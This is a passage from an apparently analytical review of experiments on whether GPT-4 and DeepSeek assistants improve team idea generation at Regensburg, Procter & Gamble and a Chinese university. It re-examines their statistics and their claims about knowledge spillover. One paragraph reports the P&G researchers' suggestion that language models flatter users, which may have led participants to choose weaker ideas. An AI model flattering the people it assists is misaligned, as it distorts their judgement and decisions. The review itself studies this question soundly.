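| Overall | 4.58 | 3.55 | 1.04 | 29% | 4.45 |
| Originality | 4.82 | 3.89 | 0.93 | 24% | 2.84 |
| Paradigm relatedness | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 27% | 2.97 |
| Acceptability | 5.93 | 4.90 | 1.03 | 21% | 3.65 |
| Implementability | 4.03 | 2.94 | 1.08 | 37% | 3.50 |
| Applicability | 4.33 | 3.88 | 0.46 | 12% | 1.40 |
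| Effectiveness | 4.24 | 3.44 | 0.79 | 23% | 2.31 |
| Implicational explicitness | 4.00 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 23% | 2.05 |
| Completeness | 4.50 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 59% | 4.43 |
| Clarity | 4.65 | 3.03 | 1.63 | 54% | 4.16 |

The teams with GPT-4 did better on every criterion, though the difference in applicability was not significant (p = 0.167). The overall gain was about 1.3 SD, which is very large for a study of this kind.

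The biggest gains were in completeness and clarity, the two criteria on which a language model can help most without improving the idea. Together with implicational explicitness, they make up the specificity dimension, which accounts for 43 percent of the overall difference. Without the three specificity marks, the difference falls from 1.04 points to 0.88, so higher marks for specificity do not account for the whole gain. Better writing could still explain more than 43 percent of it, because a proposal that spells out who does what may also strike a judge as easier to implement. Gindert and Müller do not report editing the proposals to a common length or format, which would have reduced this problem. They also do not report how closely the three judges agreed.

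The percentages should be treated with some caution because the scale starts at 1, not 0. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the overall gain would be 41 percent instead of 29. The difference in points is the safer figure. The paper also reports the smallest gain as 21 percent, for acceptability, but its own averages show a gain of only about 12 percent for applicability. It also calls the effect on acceptability medium, although a t of 3.65 with 24 ideas per condition implies an effect of about 1.05 standard deviations, well above the usual 0.8 threshold for a large effect.

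Gindert and Müller also expected AI to produce more revolutionary ideas. The judges' panel sorted ideas with Abernathy and Clark's matrix, which classifies innovations by whether they keep or overturn existing technology and markets. Only the 24 health-care ideas entered this analysis, because the second task had already fixed the problem as autonomous driving. Access to the assistant correlated at 0.28 with revolutionary ideas (p = 0.193) and at 0.21 with regular ideas (p = 0.328), which keep both technology and markets as they are. The unaided teams leaned towards niche ideas, which use familiar technology to open a new market. None of these correlations was significant. With 24 ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation with revolutionary ideas runs from about –0.14 to 0.61, so the true relationship could be anywhere from slightly negative to quite strongly positive.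 Gindert and Müller consider the hypothesis partially confirmed, which is generous, especially as regular ideas, the most conservative type, also became somewhat more common.

The assisted teams were faster, averaging 39 minutes on the first task and 27 on the second, compared with 42 and 38 for the unaided teams. Over both tasks, they took 66 minutes against 80, or about 17 percent less time. The paper's discussion gives a saving of 27.5 percent, which is close to the figure for the second task alone. The bigger saving in the second task may mean that teams had learned to use the tool, or that the car task suited it better. Since the health-care task came first, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The 45-minute limit may also have hidden some of the difference in the first task, because the unaided teams used nearly all of that time.

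Students with the assistant reported an average satisfaction of 9.22 out of 10, compared with 7.48 for the others. Gindert and Müller say the survey measured satisfaction with LLMs, which is an odd thing to ask students who had not used one in the session. They call the difference significant but report neither a test nor the spread of the answers. If the students with AI did enjoy the session more, extra effort could explain some of their higher ratings.

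### Two ideas from one team

The t-tests treat the 48 ideas as independent, but each team contributed two, and a team with a bright member or a good writer is likely to do well on both. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical research, call this a unit-of-analysis error. It makes p-values too small, so researchers may see an effect where there is none.

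The correction is short. Suppose idea scores within a condition have a variance of σ², and the correlation between a team's two scores is ρ (rho). If the two scores were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/2. With the correlation, it is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

The variance is therefore larger by a factor of 1 + ρ, and the standard error by the square root of that. Since t is the difference divided by its standard error,

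corrected t = t / √(1 + ρ)

This is a special case of the factor 1 + (M – 1)ρ from Higgins and colleagues, where M is the number of observations per group. If ρ is 0, a team's second idea is as informative as one from a new team. If ρ is 1, the second idea adds nothing, and the study has 24 useful observations instead of 48. If ρ is 0.5, the study has the equivalent of 32.

The threshold for significance also rises a little. According to *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, the degrees of freedom for such a test depend on the number of groups. With 24 teams, there are 22 degrees of freedom (24 minus 2), so t has to exceed 2.07. This holds even though the researchers assigned students to conditions individually, because the students then worked in teams that each belonged to a single condition.

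Gindert and Müller do not report ρ, so estimating it takes some guesswork. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results from 857 groups in *g versus c* and found that a group's general performance across a set of tests correlated at 0.26 with its result on a separate task. Two single tasks might correlate less, since a score based on one test is less reliable than one based on several. But the Regensburg teams did two similar tasks in one session, for the same judges, and the same person may have written up both proposals. ρ could easily be above 0.26, particularly for the clarity scores.

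| Criterion | Published t | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.45 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 3.15 |
| Originality | 2.84 | 2.53 | 2.32 | 2.01 |
| Paradigm relatedness | 2.97 | 2.65 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| Acceptability | 3.65 | 3.26 | 2.98 | 2.58 |
| Implementability | 3.50 | 3.11 | 2.85 | 2.47 |
| Applicability | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Effectiveness | 2.31 | 2.06 | 1.89 | 1.63 |
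| Implicational explicitness | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| Completeness | 4.43 | 3.94 | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Clarity | 4.16 | 3.71 | 3.40 | 2.94 |

The overall gain remains significant even in the worst case. At ρ = 0.5, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.63 points, so the assistant's effect could have been anywhere from modest to very large. The time saving also remains significant, with its t falling from 3.92 to 3.20 at ρ = 0.5 and to 2.77 at ρ = 1. The effectiveness result is less secure, since its t is already just below the threshold at ρ = 0.26 and drops to 1.89 at ρ = 0.5. Implicational explicitness misses the new threshold even without a correction for ρ.

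The paper backs up its t-tests with two further analyses, but neither solves this problem. The first is a set of linear regressions. A regression with a single yes-or-no predictor, here whether the team had AI, is a t-test in another form, so the p-values nearly match. The second is a bootstrap, which draws 1,000 new samples from the data and repeats the tests on each. Gindert and Müller do not say that they drew whole teams instead of single ideas, and drawing single ideas would keep the error. Even so, the average p-values were often above 0.05 for applicability, effectiveness and implicational explicitness, the same three criteria that fail after the correction.

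If the deposited data link each idea to its team, a researcher could average each team's two scores and compare the 12 averages in one condition with the 12 in the other. This would give the right standard error without having to guess ρ.

### Ten tests at once

Gindert and Müller ran ten tests on the ratings, one for each criterion and one for the overall score, and judged each at the 5 percent level. If the assistant had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40 percent. Running ten tests cannot explain nine significant results, but it does make the weaker individual results less trustworthy.

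The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. Each result must then be significant at 0.5 percent, which requires a t of about 3.12 with 22 degrees of freedom. At ρ = 0.5, only the overall score, completeness and clarity meet this threshold. Acceptability and implementability narrowly miss it, and originality and paradigm relatedness fall well short. Bonferroni is too strict here because the nine criteria overlap and the overall score is their average, but the order of the results is still informative. The evidence is strongest that assisted teams wrote fuller and clearer proposals, fairly good that their ideas were more workable, and weaker that they were more novel. It is weakest for relevance, which covers applicability and effectiveness.

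Statistical methods cannot correct for differences between the two rooms. NIH warns about trials in which one person delivers the treatment to every recipient, because a charismatic instructor could produce the whole effect. In Regensburg, the assisted teams had their own room, an introduction to the tool and a question session. If the presenter was inspiring, or the mood in that room was better, all 12 teams would have benefited. This effect is probably small compared with the gain of a full point. Running several sessions of each kind with different presenters would have shown whether it mattered.

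### Why the spillover hypothesis remained untested

Gindert and Müller tested their spillover hypothesis only with the quality ratings. When these rose, they concluded that LLMs "significantly enhanced knowledge spillover".

Gindert and Müller did not record what each student knew before the session, or which facts moved from the personas to the team or from one student to another. Their result therefore provides little evidence about KSTE, even apart from the theory's focus on new firms. The theory, as they applied it, predicted a gain in quality, but anyone would expect the same gain from a good writing aid.

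Their claim about diversity has a similar gap. They hypothesised that AI would make ideas more diverse "in terms of novelty and feasibility", and took higher average ratings for originality, paradigm relatedness and feasibility as support. However, an average rating cannot measure diversity. If all 12 assisted teams had proposed the same highly original scheme, their average originality would have been high even though their ideas were identical. Measuring diversity requires comparing the ideas with one another, for example by having raters group similar proposals. The study therefore leaves open whether teams that draw on one source end up with similar ideas, as spillover theory suggests they may.

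Even if the experiment had measured spillover, its effect would be hard to isolate because the tool changed several things at once. It split problems into parts, brought in four points of view, kept a written record and held back each solution until the members agreed. The unaided teams had a Google form. Splitting up a problem and considering it from four points of view could help any team, even if those views came from a printed card. The assisted teams could also type to the personas without waiting for a turn. If this reduced production blocking, as Gindert and Müller believe, part of the gain came from better-run meetings rather than new knowledge. A third condition, with the same software and steps but no language model, would have shown what the model added, but not whether the addition was knowledge or better prose.

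Gindert and Müller acknowledge much of this in their limitations. They write that the study does not fully explain the role of spillover, that students' existing knowledge may have influenced the outcome, and that the effect of AI is hard to separate from team dynamics and individual creativity. They recommend that future studies distinguish what users contribute from what the AI contributes. These statements are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the data support applying KSTE.

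A researcher could use the recordings to check whether each fact in an assisted team's proposal first appeared in a persona's message or a student's. This would give an upper limit on how much knowledge came from the model, since a student may have known a fact before the persona mentioned it. It would not show whether students in assisted teams shared less with each other than students in unaided teams did, because there is no matching record of what the unaided teams said aloud.

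A new experiment could collect both, but it would need a different model, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger, so a repeat might find a larger gain. A different result would not by itself mean that the Regensburg result was wrong.

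## The Procter & Gamble experiment: professionals working alone and in pairs

Unlike the Regensburg students, who knew little about the industries they were designing for, the 791 employees in the experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) worked on problems from their own business units. They had been at the company for an average of 11 years. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) found that the assistant clearly improved the proposals of people working alone. Pairs with the assistant also scored higher than unaided pairs, but that difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

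### How the workshops ran

The one-day workshops took place online between May and July 2024. Participants came from four business units (baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care) in Europe and the Americas. One problem was how to change customers' dosing habits so that a product did more for their health. Participants wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal of one or two pages. The best proposals would go to the heads of the business units.

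| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| In pairs | 115 pairs | 126 pairs |

Every pair had one commercial employee and one from research and development (R&D), the mix P&G normally uses in the early stages of a product. Most partners did not know each other. They talked over Microsoft Teams, and one of them shared a screen and submitted the solution. Everyone in the AI conditions first had an hour's training and received a set of suggested prompts. Only 38 percent used the prompts, and those who didn't did just as well.

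The researchers did not tell participants that there were several conditions, and they gave out rewards separately within each one. This gave the unaided groups little reason to compete against AI. But people had enrolled to learn about generative AI, and those who had to start without it may have been disappointed and made less effort. About three-quarters of all participants had access to ChatGPT at work, so some in the unaided groups could have used it secretly. Probably not many did, because the unaided groups' proposals were less than half as long as those of the AI groups.

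The experiment had far fewer pairs than planned. The public plan for the study, *Generative AI & TeamWork* (Ayoubi, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani, 2024), listed targets of 182 pairs with AI, 182 pairs without it, 94 individuals with AI and 30 without it. If one member of a pair did not turn up, the other worked alone, which probably explains why the final groups of individuals were so large. A partner's absence has little to do with the characteristics of the person who did turn up, so this should not have distorted the results much. But it left 241 pairs instead of 364 for comparing pairs with and without AI.

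Nineteen evaluators rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from, and each proposal received about three ratings. The evaluators were students or recent graduates in business or engineering who had been trained in P&G's criteria, so "expert" overstates their qualifications. They agreed only moderately. The intraclass correlation for a single rating was 0.45, which implies a reliability of about 0.7 for the average of three. But in the earlier working paper, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) also reported a correlation of only 0.198 between evaluators, which would imply a reliability of about 0.4. The journal version omits this figure and adds a measure of agreement that gives most of the credit for near misses, which comes to 0.66. Random disagreement does not favour either condition, but it shrinks effects measured in standard deviations.

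### What the assistant added to a pair

Dell'Acqua and colleagues mainly compare each group with people who worked alone without AI. The last row of the table shows the comparison between pairs.

| Comparison | Difference in quality (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided pairs against unaided individuals | 0.245 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| Individuals with AI against unaided individuals | 0.373 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
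| Pairs with AI against unaided individuals | 0.392 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| Pairs with AI against unaided pairs | 0.147 | –0.10 to 0.39 |

The third row combines the effect of having a colleague with the effect of having the assistant. A company that already uses pairs would gain only 0.147 SD by adding the assistant (0.392 minus 0.245). Dell'Acqua and colleagues equate 0.39 SD with an improvement of about 10 percent, so 0.147 SD corresponds to roughly 4 percent.

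They report a p-value of 0.242 for this difference, from which the interval follows. A p-value of that size means that the difference is about 1.17 times its standard error, so the standard error is 0.147 / 1.17 = 0.126. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.147 ± 1.96 × 0.126 = –0.10 to 0.39

The assistant may therefore have made pairs' work slightly worse, had no effect on it, or helped pairs as much as it helped people working alone. Adjusting for business unit, date, seniority, experience, gender and earlier use of AI changes the difference only slightly, to 0.156 SD (p = 0.216).

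With this standard error, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least 0.35 SD. To detect an effect of 0.147 SD as reliably, the researchers would have needed almost 1,400 pairs. In the public plan, the field for the smallest detectable effect is blank. A company that runs hundreds of sessions a year might still care about a gain of 4 percent, but this experiment is too small to show whether it would get one.

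The gain in Regensburg was about 1.3 SD, nearly nine times the gain at P&G. Even after allowing for a correlation of 0.5 between each team's two ideas, the low end of the Regensburg interval is about 0.56 SD, above the high end at P&G. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Each Regensburg score averaged nine marks from a panel of three, which should contain less random error than the roughly three overall ratings used at P&G. The Regensburg software also led teams through a series of steps, and the students had no experience of their industries.

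The P&G result for individuals is more typical of research on AI assistance. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a statistical summary of 1,955 results on many kinds of task, found that people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 SD. The P&G estimate of 0.373 SD is lower, but its interval includes 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured AI on its own, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone. The P&G experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, so it cannot show whether the employees improved on what GPT-4 would have submitted without them.

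### The top tenth of proposals

P&G was most interested in exceptional ideas, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues also counted how often each group's proposals ranked in the top 10%. They report percentages, from which the numbers of proposals can be calculated.

| Condition | Proposals in the top tenth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 9 of 154 | 5.8% |
| Alone, with AI | 12 of 155 | 7.7% |
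| Unaided pairs | 11 of 115 | 9.6% |
| Pairs with AI | 19 of 126 | 15.1% |

Pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth than people working alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as roughly three times the chance, though the two rates, 15.1 and 5.8 percent, give a ratio of 2.6. Pairs with AI were 5.5 points more likely to reach the top tenth than unaided pairs (p = 0.19), with a 95 percent interval from about –2.7 to 13.7. That difference amounts to seven proposals, since 19 of the 126 pairs with AI reached the top tenth and 12 would have done so at the unaided pairs' rate.

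Seven proposals are weak evidence for the "multiplicative effect" that Fortune (2025) attributed to combining diverse human expertise with AI. The evidence that a colleague helps someone who already has AI is a little stronger, since pairs with AI reached the top tenth more often than individuals with AI (p = 0.061). However, that result misses the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers turned to exceptional proposals only during the study. Each proposal also received so few ratings that luck has a large influence on which ones rank highest.

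### Better ideas, worse choices

Because everyone wrote down five ideas before choosing one, Dell'Acqua and colleagues could assess the quality of the ideas separately from how well people chose among them. The five ideas were better on average with AI, for both individuals and pairs. The gap between a team's best and worst ideas stayed about the same, so AI seems to have improved good and bad ideas alike.

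Fixing the number of recorded ideas at five was meant to rule out an advantage from having more ideas, but it probably did so only in part. The suggested prompts included instructions for the assistant to produce 20 ideas, revise them, and pick the best ten. A team that followed them could have submitted the five best ideas from a much longer list, so some of the rise in average quality may come from having more ideas to choose from.

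The evaluators' 1,595 ratings cover the 550 finished proposals. The article's main text does not identify who rated the 2,750 initial ideas, five from each individual or pair. If a language model did, it may have given higher ratings to ideas that another language model had worded.

Pairs working without AI were best at choosing among their ideas. They picked their highest-rated idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent in the AI conditions and 20 percent for a random choice. The 13-point difference between pairs with and without AI is barely significant, with a 95 percent interval from just above 0 to about 25 points.

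A simple calculation shows how much quality a team could lose by choosing its best idea less often. If idea quality follows a bell curve, the best of five ideas is on average 1.16 SD above the mean, and the other four average 0.29 SD below it. A team that chooses its best idea half the time, and otherwise takes one of the others at random, ends up on average with an idea 0.44 SD above the mean. If it chooses its best idea only 37 percent of the time, the figure falls to 0.25 SD. An assistant would have to raise average quality by about 0.19 SD to make up the difference. The true loss is probably smaller, because a team that misses its best idea may well choose its second best. At P&G, average quality rose enough to outweigh the poorer choices, so the ideas people chose with AI were still better than those chosen without it.

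Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that language models tend to flatter their users, and that people may think less deeply about ideas they did not work out themselves. The assistant may also have described all five ideas so well that the weak ones were harder to spot. These explanations are guesses, and some participants may not have used AI to choose at all. If the assistant does impair judgement, a pair might do best to use it to produce ideas and then choose without it, though the researchers did not test this.

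### Longer proposals and copied sentences

Without AI, people working alone wrote 381 words on average, and pairs wrote about 30 more. With AI, individuals wrote about 886 words and pairs about 925. The evaluators could not see which condition a proposal came from, but a difference of more than 500 words is a strong clue to whether AI was used. They may also have rated the longer proposals higher for their detail and fluency.

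Dell'Acqua and colleagues have three replies. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed the effects of AI. The initial ideas from participants with AI were already better before anyone had written a full proposal.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a relationship found in texts of about 400 words may not hold at 900. Extra words from a tired employee may also add less than extra words from a language model, which can easily fill in a budget or a list of next steps. A count of mistakes does not measure how well a text is organised or how convincing it sounds. The third reply is the best, but it depends on who rated the initial ideas and how much the assistant had polished their wording. As in Regensburg, ratings of proposals edited to a common length would settle the question, but the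 article reports none.

Ratings of novelty, impact and business potential followed the same pattern as overall quality, while feasibility did not differ significantly between the groups. In Regensburg, the evidence was stronger for workability than for novelty. The P&G pattern is harder to explain by fuller writing alone, since a detailed plan should also make an idea look more feasible. But a judge impressed by a text may raise several scores at once, and the P&G evaluators did not rate clarity or completeness separately.

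Much of the extra text came straight from the assistant. The researchers counted a sentence as retained if it was at least 90 percent similar to one the assistant had written, excluding sentences that came from participants' own prompts. Many participants retained more than 75 percent of the assistant's content, while a smaller group kept none and apparently used it only to think things through. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that participants whose proposals came entirely from the assistant had sent it 23.9 prompts on average, so heavy copying did not always mean little work. Perhaps these participants put their knowledge into the questions and let the assistant write the answers. The share of copied sentences does not measure how much knowledge came from the participant and how much from the assistant.

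### The gap between commercial and technical staff

The evidence closest to a knowledge spillover concerns how technical the proposals were, which evaluators rated from 1 to 7. Low scores meant commercial ideas, such as a new advertising message. Among people working alone without AI, commercial employees tended to propose commercial ideas and R&D employees technical ones. With AI, the two groups' scores had almost the same distribution.

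This result fits spillover theory's prediction that gaps between specialists would shrink. However, Dell'Acqua and colleagues show the change in a graph but do not estimate the gap or test whether AI reduced it. The gap may have shrunk a great deal without disappearing.

A less interesting explanation is that the copied text may have made proposals look more balanced without adding knowledge. Suppose a chemist proposes a tablet that dissolves more slowly, and the assistant adds three paragraphs on price, packaging and shelf space. An evaluator might lower the technical score from 6 to 4 even though the idea has not changed. The assistant has added knowledge only if those paragraphs contain something useful that the chemist did not know, rather than generic points about price and packaging.

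Even if the spillover is real, the chemist may not come away knowing any more. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their skills. The consultants did better than a control group on three tasks, but afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions. P&G's employees may likewise have had the extra knowledge only for the day, which would be enough for one proposal but would not raise their absorptive capacity.

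The narrower gap also does little to explain the higher ratings. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that quality did not vary significantly with how technical a proposal was. Moderately technical proposals could still have done better than those at either extreme, but the researchers do not report testing this. So the assistant may have made specialists' proposals both more alike and better, without the similarity causing the improvement.

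Each pair included both kinds of specialist, but the scores of pairs working without AI still formed two clusters, one commercial and one technical. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in their discussion that these pairs' proposals were balanced, but the clusters suggest that this may be true only on average, with few individual proposals balanced. The researchers think that the more influential partner often decided the direction. With AI, the scores had a single peak, and the researchers conclude that the assistant reduced this dominance.

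They measure the two peaks with a bimodality coefficient, which fell from 0.564 for unaided pairs to 0.482 for pairs with the assistant. On the usual version of this measure, a completely flat distribution scores about 0.556, and higher values suggest two peaks. The unaided pairs scored only slightly above that, and with 115 of them, the difference could be due to chance. The article gives no interval for either figure. A single peak also doesn't show that the quieter partner spoke up more. If the assistant adds commercial paragraphs to technical proposals and technical paragraphs to commercial ones, the peaks will merge regardless of who dominates the conversation.

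The researchers have data that could help to separate these explanations. They recorded every prompt and response and transcribed the pairs' conversations, and Ayoubi and colleagues listed the transcripts among the study's main outcomes. The journal article reports no analysis of what the partners told each other. Counting the facts each partner mentioned would test whether teammates exchange less information when they have an assistant. The transcripts should also cover unaided pairs, which would allow a comparison that was not possible in Regensburg.

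### Staff new to product development

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also divided participants by whether product development was a core part of their job. Pairs counted as core if at least one partner had such a job. The table shows each group's score in standard deviations, with the average for all unaided individuals set at 0.

| Condition | Not a core job | Core job |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | –0.01 | 0.01 |
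| Alone, with AI | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Unaided pairs | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Pairs with AI | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The researchers emphasise that less familiar employees working alone with AI did as well as unaided pairs with a core member (0.32 in both cases), and conclude that AI can replace the guidance of a more experienced colleague. They also write that the less familiar employees did relatively poorly when working alone without AI, but in the table these employees scored practically the same as their colleagues in core jobs. Experience with product development gave people working alone no measurable advantage, so the less familiar employees had no disadvantage for AI to offset.

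Spillover theory predicts that people far from the needed knowledge gain more, provided they can absorb it. The gain for the less familiar employees was smaller among individuals (0.324 SD against 0.433) but larger among pairs (0.31 SD against 0.09). The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two gains runs from about –0.3 to 0.5 SD for individuals and from about –0.4 to 0.8 SD for pairs, so neither comparison confirms or refutes the prediction.

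This is also a poor test of the theory, because even the less familiar employees worked in the business unit whose problem they were solving. Someone who sells toothpaste knows a lot about toothpaste buyers, even if they have never developed a product. A better test would give some participants a problem from a different industry and measure beforehand what they knew about it.

### How far the assistant replaces a colleague

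The assistant helped pairs about 40 percent as much as it helped individuals (0.147 SD against 0.373 SD). Because a pair already has a human partner, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reason that whatever helps both individuals and pairs must be something other than a partner's contribution, such as faster writing. They attribute about 40 percent of the individual gain to this kind of help and the remaining 60 percent to the assistant doing part of what a partner does. They call the split indicative rather than causal because individuals and pairs use AI in different ways.

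The statistical uncertainty is at least as serious a problem. The gains for individuals and pairs differ by 0.226 SD, with a 95 percent interval from about –0.10 to 0.55. The share of the individual gain attributed to replacing a partner would be zero if the two gains were equal and 100 percent if pairs gained nothing. Pairs may also have gained less because two people had to agree on what to ask while only one shared the screen. This could have happened even if the assistant replaced nothing a partner does.

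*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites the experiment as suggesting that the benefits of AI and of human collaboration can be additive. If they were fully additive, pairs with AI would have scored 0.245 + 0.373 = 0.618 SD above unaided individuals, but they scored only 0.392 SD above. The estimates suggest that the benefits overlap, though they are too uncertain to rule out full addition.

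Overlap would fit spillover theory if the assistant and the colleague supply some of the same knowledge, but colleagues also provide encouragement and company. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm and energy rose more in the other three groups than among unaided individuals: by 0.269 SD for unaided pairs, 0.457 SD for individuals with AI and 0.635 SD for pairs with AI. Motivation therefore remains a possible cause of the higher ratings, as it was in Regensburg.

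### Limits and funding

The experiment covers one company, one day and the earliest stage of product development. Pairs of near-strangers on a video call may use an assistant differently from colleagues who have worked together for years. A larger team has more specialists whose knowledge could go unmentioned, so an assistant might help it more, or distract it more. The participants had little experience with prompting and used GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, argues in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, that the results may therefore be a lower bound. That is plausible for the quality of the ideas but less clear for the choice among them. People with AI chose worse than unaided pairs, and a more persuasive assistant could make people even less critical.

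P&G had a stake in the research. It funded Harvard Business School's AI institute between 2023 and 2025, and it paid one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, as a consultant in 2021 and 2022. Four of the eleven people who signed *The Cybernetic Teammate* work for the company. The researchers state that they kept full intellectual independence, and Mollick writes that P&G had no control over the results or data. Blind ratings and a public plan limit how much anyone's hopes could influence the main comparisons. They protect less well against selective emphasis in later analyses, such as the count of top proposals and the study of how people chose their ideas, which does not appear in the 2025 working paper.

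## The timing experiment: when a team gets the assistant

At Procter & Gamble, people with an assistant had better ideas than people without one, but were worse at choosing among them than unaided pairs. If an assistant is more useful for producing ideas than for choosing them, a team's results may depend on when it gets one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Late to Prune* with 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. Teams that had an assistant for 15 minutes while they collected ideas received clearly higher ratings than unaided teams. Teams that had it for the next 15 minutes, while they chose and developed their ideas, scored only slightly higher than unaided teams, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

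Huang and colleagues argue that early access gave teams more ideas to choose from, which could raise ratings even if the assistant's ideas were no better than the students' own. Their software recorded what members wrote and what the assistant answered, so they could trace the assistant's ideas through the team's chat and into the final proposals. Neither the Regensburg nor the P&G paper reports doing this.

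### One assistant, five schedules

Each team had 40 minutes to design at least one creative and feasible product or service that merged two everyday objects. The pairs included a backpack and a pet accessory, a refrigerator and a calendar, and shoes and a map. In the first 15 minutes, the search stage, members were asked to collect as many ideas as possible without deciding anything. In the next 15, the selection stage, they had to pick their best ideas and develop them. The last 10 minutes were for checking and submitting the proposals.

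The members sat at partitioned desks and could communicate only by typing in a shared chat. Each also had a private page for notes and, when the schedule allowed it, a private panel for asking the assistant questions. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2. Other members saw its answers only if the member who asked passed them on.

Two industry experts and two doctoral researchers scored every proposal without knowing which team or schedule it came from. Originality made up 70 percent of the score, while appropriateness (usefulness and feasibility) and elaboration made up 15 percent each. A team's rating is the average score of the proposals it submitted.

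| Schedule | Teams | Queries per team | Rating | Difference from unaided teams (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: search stage only | 30 | 14.9 | 4.88 | 0.49 (0.18 to 0.79) |
| Early, with a warning | 29 | 12.5 | 4.71 | 0.32 (–0.03 to 0.67) |
| Continuous: all three stages | 30 | 30.0 | 4.87 | 0.48 (0.18 to 0.78) |
| Late: selection stage only | 30 | 13.8 | 4.52 | 0.13 (–0.19 to 0.46) |
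| Unaided | 29 | – | 4.39 | – |

Teams with early access to the assistant scored 0.83 SD higher than teams with no access (p = 0.002). They also scored 0.36 points, or 0.62 SD, higher than teams with late access (p = 0.018), although the two groups asked the assistant roughly the same number of questions. Teams with continuous access did no better than teams with early access.

The difference between early and late access is less certain than the difference between early access and none. Huang and colleagues made eight comparisons between schedules, so they had to allow for chance findings. The correction they had chosen in advance, which limits the share of false positives among significant results, raises the p-value for early against late access to 0.048. Two stricter corrections, which limit the chance of even one false positive, raise it to 0.086 and 0.107. The advantage of early access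 over none remains significant under all three corrections. Late access may also have helped somewhat, since the interval for its effect reaches 0.46 points.

The raters agreed only modestly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.44 for the average of all four. Some of this disagreement came from differences in strictness, which cancel out when schedules are compared, because the strictest rater (average 3.05) and the most lenient (average 5.36) each scored every team. The more worrying disagreement is over the gain from early access, which was 0.78 points in the industry experts' scores but only 0.20, and not significant, in the doctoral researchers' scores. Both pairs of raters still scored early access above late access.

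Compared with unaided teams, early teams gained most in elaboration (0.70 points), followed by appropriateness (0.53) and originality (0.43). Because originality has the largest weight, it still accounts for about 62 percent of the overall gain. Text quality, which raters scored separately, rose by 0.50 points. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, warn that fluent AI text can inflate evaluators' scores regardless of the idea's quality, and they recommend putting ideas into a common format before scoring. Huang and colleagues do not report doing this, so better prose may explain part of the gain, as in the two earlier experiments.

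### Why a late idea gets in unexamined

Huang and colleagues explain the timing effect with a model of how teams screen their ideas. The team weighs any idea that arrives before the screening against all the others when choosing which to keep. After the screening, the team has little time left, and comparing a new idea with those already chosen would take time away from developing them, so the team adds the new idea to the list without comparing it.

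The team could also save time by ignoring the new idea. In the model, the team keeps the idea because it expects some credit for every extra proposal. That expectation was reasonable in the experiment, because the instructions said that quantity would count a little and that the ten best teams would win a bonus. A team that expected no credit for quantity might behave differently.

The model splits the advantage of early over late access into three parts:

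Q_E − Q_L = [M_k(n + a) − M_k(n)] + r/(k + r) × [M_k(n) − μ] + [h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))]

Here Q_E and Q_L are the expected average quality of a team's proposals with early and late access. The team has n ideas of its own, an early assistant adds another a ideas, and the team keeps the best k. M_k(N) is the expected average quality of the best k out of N ideas, and μ is the average quality of all ideas. A team with late access adds r unexamined ideas to the k it chose. It has B units of development time, and the assistant's help adds the equivalent of β more. The function h(e) is the quality a proposal gains from e units of development time.

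| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Screening premium: M_k(n + a) − M_k(n) | An early team picks its proposals from a larger pool |
| Dilution of quality: r/(k + r) × [M_k(n) − μ] | Unexamined ideas are average ones, so they pull down a set of chosen ideas |
| Dilution of development: h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r)) | A late team spreads its time over more proposals, though the assistant's help can make up for this |

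### The best two of twenty

At the end of the search stage, early teams had about 20 distinct ideas in their notes, while unaided teams had about 4. To estimate how much a larger pool of ideas helps, Huang and colleagues assume that idea quality follows a bell curve, that the assistant's ideas are neither better nor worse than the students', and that each team keeps its two best.

Statisticians have worked out how far the best draws from a bell curve lie above its average. With four draws, the best is on average 1.03 SD above it and the second best 0.30 SD, so the best two average 0.66 SD. With 20 draws, the figures are 1.87 and 1.41 SD, and the best two average 1.64 SD. The larger pool is therefore worth

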